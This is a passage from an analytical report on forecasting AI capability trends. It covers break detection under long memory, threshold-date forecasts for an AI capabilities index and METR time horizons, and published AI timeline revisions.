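To test its own method, Anthropic refitted the AECI as of each past release date, using only the data available then, and checked whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. This check is useful but limited by the number of past models. Even if there had been no false alarms among eight earlier models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31% per release.

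Nikseresht built a detector for electricity demand that allows for long memory. It works in four steps:

1. Predict each day's value from past values, using their known autocorrelations.
2. Record the prediction error, which is the part that memory does not explain.
3. For each recent day, compute how much more probable the errors since then would be if the level had shifted on that day.
4. Raise an alarm when the largest of these likelihood ratios reaches a threshold A.

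Nikseresht proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least A days, however strong the memory. But long memory delays the detection of a real shift. The forecasts gradually adjust to the shift, so after k days its effect on the prediction error has shrunk roughly in proportion to k^(−d). Each new day therefore adds less evidence, and the alarm sounds only when the total reaches about log A.

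The expected delays below are for A set to 1,826 days (five years). Shift sizes are in standard deviations of the prediction error.

| Size of the level shift | d = 0 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16 days | 67 days | 350 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 4 days | 8 days | 14 days |

Small shifts are the hardest to detect under long memory. In a test on real data, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated a fall in electricity demand on the PJM grid to 9 March, early in the pandemic. In New England, 8 of its 11 alarms over nine years dated a change to within days of a documented event, such as an ice storm or blizzard.

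AI releases arrive far less often. Suppose six comparable models come out each year and an analyst accepts one false alarm in five years, so A is 30 releases. By the same formula, detecting a level shift of one standard deviation takes 7 releases (14 months) if d = 0, 19 releases (a little over three years) if d = 0.2 and about 50 releases (more than eight years) if d = 0.3. Detecting a shift of two standard deviations takes only two or three releases in all three cases.

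Long memory delays the detection of a slope change much less than that of a level shift, because the gap from the old trend keeps growing faster than the forecasts can adjust. If the old slope is 13.6 points a year and prediction errors have a standard deviation of two points, a detector designed for slope changes would detect a doubling of the slope at the third release, after six months, whether d is 0 or 0.3. If the slope increased by half, detection would take four releases without memory and five with d = 0.3. Nikseresht's detector tests only for level shifts, so an analyst watching AI progress should also run one for slope changes.

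All these delays assume that the analyst knows the old line, the size of the errors and the strength of memory, but eight earlier models are too few to estimate any of these well. If the errors had a standard deviation of two points, Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap would have been enough for an alarm on the day it was announced. If the standard deviation was three points, the analyst would have had to wait for another model as far above the line, and Opus 4.7 was not that far above it. Even an immediate alarm would have shown only that Anthropic's record had left its old line. The analyst would have needed months more data to distinguish a jump from a faster pace.

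## What each explanation implies for threshold dates

A forecaster who can't yet tell a jump from a faster pace may still have to name a date. The 17 records in Epoch AI's first analysis are a good test case because they end in November 2025, so forecasts based on them can be checked against later models. The forecasts below are derived from Epoch AI's scores, but Epoch AI did not publish them.

### When would the index reach 170?

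Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 154.0 on 18 November 2025. If progress changed pace in 2024, the trend stood at 154.3 that day and was rising 15.5 points a year, so it would reach 170 about a year later. If a single line describes the whole series, the trend stood at 150.9 and was rising 10.9 points a year. In that case Gemini 3 Pro was 3.1 points above trend, and the date of reaching 170 depends on how much of that gap persists.

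| Explanation | Record reaches 170 |
|---|---|
| Level shift in 2023, then 15.7 points a year | 18 November 2026 |
| Slope change in 2024 | 23 November 2026 |
| One line, latest deviation persists in full | 10 May 2027 |
| One line, long memory with d = 0.32 | Late July 2027 |
| One line, latest deviation fades | 23 August 2027 |

The long-memory date is based on the assumption that a new record is set every 90 days, the average interval for these 17 records. At that rate, about a quarter of the deviation would remain when the threshold is crossed.

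The level shift, which includes a stalled year after GPT-4, fits the 17 data points far better than the slope change does, but the two explanations imply threshold dates only five days apart. The date for this threshold depends on whether the fast pace continued, not on whether it was new in 2024.

It did continue. The table compares three of the forecasts with later records.

| Record | Score | Slope change | One line, deviation persists | One line, deviation gone |
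|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.3 | 154.7 | 151.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 156.3 | 153.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 158.8 | 157.2 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.9 | 158.6 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 160.0 | 156.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 174 | 169.4 | 164.6 | 161.5 |

The slope-change forecast missed the first five records by at most 1.4 points. The single-line forecast was 3 to 6 points too low throughout, assuming the deviation had disappeared. With the full deviation carried forward, it worked until February and then was also too low.

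Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November, took the record past 170 two weeks before the slope-change date and at least six months before either single-line date. But the timing of a single crossing depends heavily on one release. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 and described it as the closest Google's models had been to the frontier since February, so the two leaders can't have been far above it. The slope-change forecast looked slightly too high that day, at 168.7, but was 4.6 points too low when Fable 5.2 was announced 17 days later.

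A score of 174 is roughly 16 times as probable under the slope change as under the single line if errors are independent, and about 7 times as probable if they have the autocorrelation estimated for each model. The score can't separate the slope change from the level shift, because both predicted nearly the same value. It is well above every forecast in the table, which could mean an unusually good AI model or a further speed-up.

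The scores come from different versions of the index, and the method Barry describes replaced the old one between those versions. Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen from 154.0 to 153.1 by September. One point corresponds to a little over three weeks at the faster pace, so the refit doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts.

The same problem now arises again at a higher score, because Fable 5.2 is about six points above Epoch AI's September line, which rises 14.2 points a year. If that deviation fades, the record reaches 180 in mid-September 2027. If it persists in full, or was a level shift, the record reaches 180 in mid-April 2027. If the pace has doubled, starting from Fable 5.2's score, the record gets there in late January 2027.

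### From two working days to a working month

When capability is measured by time horizon, a disagreement about growth becomes an even larger disagreement about dates. Going from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considered reliable on its January 2026 task suite, to 167 hours, about a working month, takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 24 months |
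| 196 days | January suite, models since 2019 | 22 months |
| 131 days | January suite, models since 2023 | 15 months |
| 105 days | *METR Time Horizons*, models since 2024 | 12 months |
| 89 days | January suite, models since 2024 | 10 months |

METR's January fits are all faster than the seven-month rate, and the fit to models since 2024 is also faster than the 105-day rate. A forecast of 24 months therefore needs a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* gives one, that reinforcement learning has limited room to expand, and describes a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as most likely. If the doubling time stayed at 105 days for another six months and then rose to seven months, the step would take about 17 and a half months.

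The starting point is also uncertain. With METR's usual error bars, the true horizon could be 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, which would move the date by three and a half months at the fast rate or seven months at the slow rate.

### How uncertainty grows with lead time

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the trend exactly and has to allow only for deviations from it. Let s² be the variance of each new shock and h the number of records ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

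- s² with independent errors;
- s²·(1 − φ^(2h))/(1 − φ²) with AR(1) errors;
- s²·(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²ₕ₋₁) with long memory, where the ψ are the slowly shrinking weights on past shocks;
- s²·h with a random walk.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error, with the first record ahead set to 1.

| Errors | 1st record | 4th | 10th | Very far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
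| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| Long memory, d = 0.3 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Long memory, d = 0.45 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.91 |
| Random walk | 1 | 2 | 3.16 | No limit |

Mild long memory appears to add little error here beyond its effect on the estimated trend. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the trend's slope, and persistent deviations make that estimate less accurate. The resulting forecast error grows in proportion to the lead time, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of the lead time.

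Long memory in the growth rates makes forecasts even more uncertain. The variance of the level h steps ahead then grows roughly as h^(2d+1), faster than for a random walk. With d = 0.3, going from one step ahead to ten multiplies the standard deviation by about six instead of three. A forecaster also has to choose between these models, and that choice can matter more than the width of any one model's range. Mills, for example, found that two plausible models of the same temperatures gave very different forecasts.

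The single line through the 17 records gives 161.5 for 9 November 2026. Assuming independent errors, the 90% range is 7.9 points either way, with an upper end of 169.3. With φ = 0.47, it is 9.9 points either way, with an upper end of 171.3, so it includes a record of 170 but not one of 174. A random walk with a shock at each record gives a range of more than 20 points either way, which includes 174 but is too wide to rule out much.

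Even 9.9 points is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the rough estimate of φ were exact and the single line were the right model. Slower growth widens the range of dates further. An error of 7.9 points shifts the threshold date by about six months when growth is 15.5 points a year and by nearly nine months when it is 10.9.

A simple line fit leaves out errors in the scores as well as persistence. An ordinary regression on the 13 reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's September data gives a 90% range of 165.4 to 170.4 for 9 November. Fable 5.2, at 174, would be more than four standard errors above the line. Epoch AI's own range for that date is nearly twice as wide, from about 164.3 to 173.9, and 174 falls at its upper edge.

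Epoch AI gets the wider range by refitting the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and then adding the scatter of the records around each line. Resampling accounts for errors that several models share, such as a misjudged benchmark difficulty, which ordinary regression treats as independent. The method does not account for correlation between successive deviations, but these 13 records show little sign of it. Their lag-one autocorrelation is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.28, much lower than the 0.47 around a single line through the earlier 17 points. One would expect a lower value if much of the earlier persistence came from fitting one line to a series that had changed pace.

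### Recent data, averages or a joint fit

A forecaster who suspects a break can drop the older data. This removes the bias from the old regime but leaves fewer points for estimating the new one. A line through all 13 reasoning-model records rises 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. A line through the last six rises 17.4 points a year, with a standard error of 2.4 if the scatter is the same. For 9 November, the short window gives 170.3, which is closer to 174 than the long window's 167.9. This is weak evidence for short windows, since one good model would also have made the steeper line look better by chance.

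When records arrive at a steady rate, the variance of a slope falls with the cube of the window's length, so halving the window makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. Allowing for a break shortens the window, so it improves the forecast only if the break is large enough. In the 17-point series, the single line's slope has a standard error of 0.7 points a year, against 1.6 for the slope after the 2024 bend. Allowing for the bend therefore helps only if ignoring it would bias the slope by more than about 1.4 points a year. If the slope change was real, the single line's bias is about 4.6 points a year, and a forecaster would do much better to allow for the bend. If the slope had changed by only a point a year, the single line would forecast better even though the change was real.

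Constant refitting also makes breaks harder to detect. Kreye and Sibbertsen tested for forecast breakdowns with a fixed model and with models refitted on a growing or moving window. The test's power rose reliably with the size of the break only when the model was fixed. Refitted models adapt to the new regime, so their errors soon stop looking unusual. An analyst can refit for the best current forecast while keeping an older trend line fixed to detect breaks. In Kreye and Sibbertsen's application, the energy crisis that began in 2021 produced a forecast breakdown for European electricity prices, while the American results were mixed.

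They also show that squared forecast errors can inherit the full memory d of the series if the forecast is biased. If the forecast is unbiased, the memory of the squared errors is at most 2d − 0.5, or zero when that is negative. For d = 0.3, the two values are 0.3 and 0.1. A long run of large errors is therefore a reason to suspect bias, even in a series with long memory. The bias may come from a break that the model omits.

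Averaging avoids having to choose one model. The four fits with and without AR(1) errors gave a 71% probability of a slope change in 2024. Weighting the two trend lines by that probability gives a forecast of 23 January 2027 for reaching ECI 170. Using the 85% probability from Epoch AI's two original models instead gives 24 December 2026, so including the models with AR(1) errors delays the forecast by a month.

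Neither average is an especially likely date under any of the models. The combined forecast has two peaks, and the average falls between them. Averaging does give a more realistic range, because it counts the disagreement between the models as uncertainty. For 9 November 2026, that disagreement adds about 13 to a variance of roughly 24. The weights depend on which candidate models the analyst includes. The level shift would get most of the weight if it were included, which would move the average toward mid-November 2026 because its forecast is almost the same as the slope change's.

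**Joint estimation** of breaks and memory has the best evidence behind it where data are plentiful. In Nikseresht's tests on electricity demand, it gave more accurate day-ahead forecasts than using breaks found by a search that ignored memory. Kreye and Sibbertsen cite work by Paza Mboya and Sibbertsen that derives optimal forecasts for series with both breaks and long memory. Seventeen data points are too few for this kind of fit. In this example, joint estimation would also change the range more than the central date, which would hardly move because Gemini 3 Pro lay only 0.3 points from the joined lines, leaving almost no deviation to carry forward.

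### What published timelines assume

The best-documented AI forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecast dates have moved both earlier and later within a year.

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI Futures Project's previous model had, in large part because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

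In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable progress with the group's own scenario and found it running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At a constant 65%, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the takeoff further, leaving aside any help from AI itself.

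By August the group had become less confident in time horizons as a basis for forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named two "huge weaknesses". The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upward as effective compute grows, which can change the forecast enormously. This is the choice between a straight line and a smooth acceleration, and past data can't decide it.

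Their favored alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend until uplift reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. This method still extrapolates an exponential trend, but its endpoint is easier to connect to the event they want to date.

The November update was a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman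 AI Researcher before 2029.

| Method in the November update | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can feed on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
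| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The main reason for the revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

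When a model assigns such a low probability to an observation, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The update leans toward the model being wrong and focuses on parameters and mechanisms to fix. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's share of about 80% would correspond to an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would have required a much smaller revision.

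The dates also depend on the path to the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues' forecast moved later when they required their model runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The May requirement excludes runs that match only the November figure, which tend to be growing faster in November.

Their case combines a trend fit with reports from inside companies about how much work AI does and a mechanism in which AI improves AI research and the improvement compounds. The mechanism gives a reason to expect the deviation to grow instead of fading. But the evidence overlaps, because METR studied Anthropic, the automation trend comes from Anthropic, and the model conditions on METR's estimate. Agreement among the six methods is therefore weaker support than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. Several of the methods also extend a recent trend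 without allowing for a return to the old pace.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) initially endorsed METR's findings and then decided that people were updating on them too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of the faster pace, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely one. In that case, the pace depends partly on how quickly Anthropic can keep adding hardware, and less of it would compound by itself. Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow that step, and METR's report contains no evidence about it, so a better estimate of the trend would not settle this disagreement.

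Recent experience favors forecasters who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were also too low.

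These errors are good evidence that old trend lines ran too low in this period. They are much weaker evidence about how to correct the next forecast, because all the forecasters faced the same run of fast progress. If one persistent deviation caused all the misses, they count as little more than one observation, and a forecaster who adds the whole miss to the next prediction is assuming that the deviation will last.
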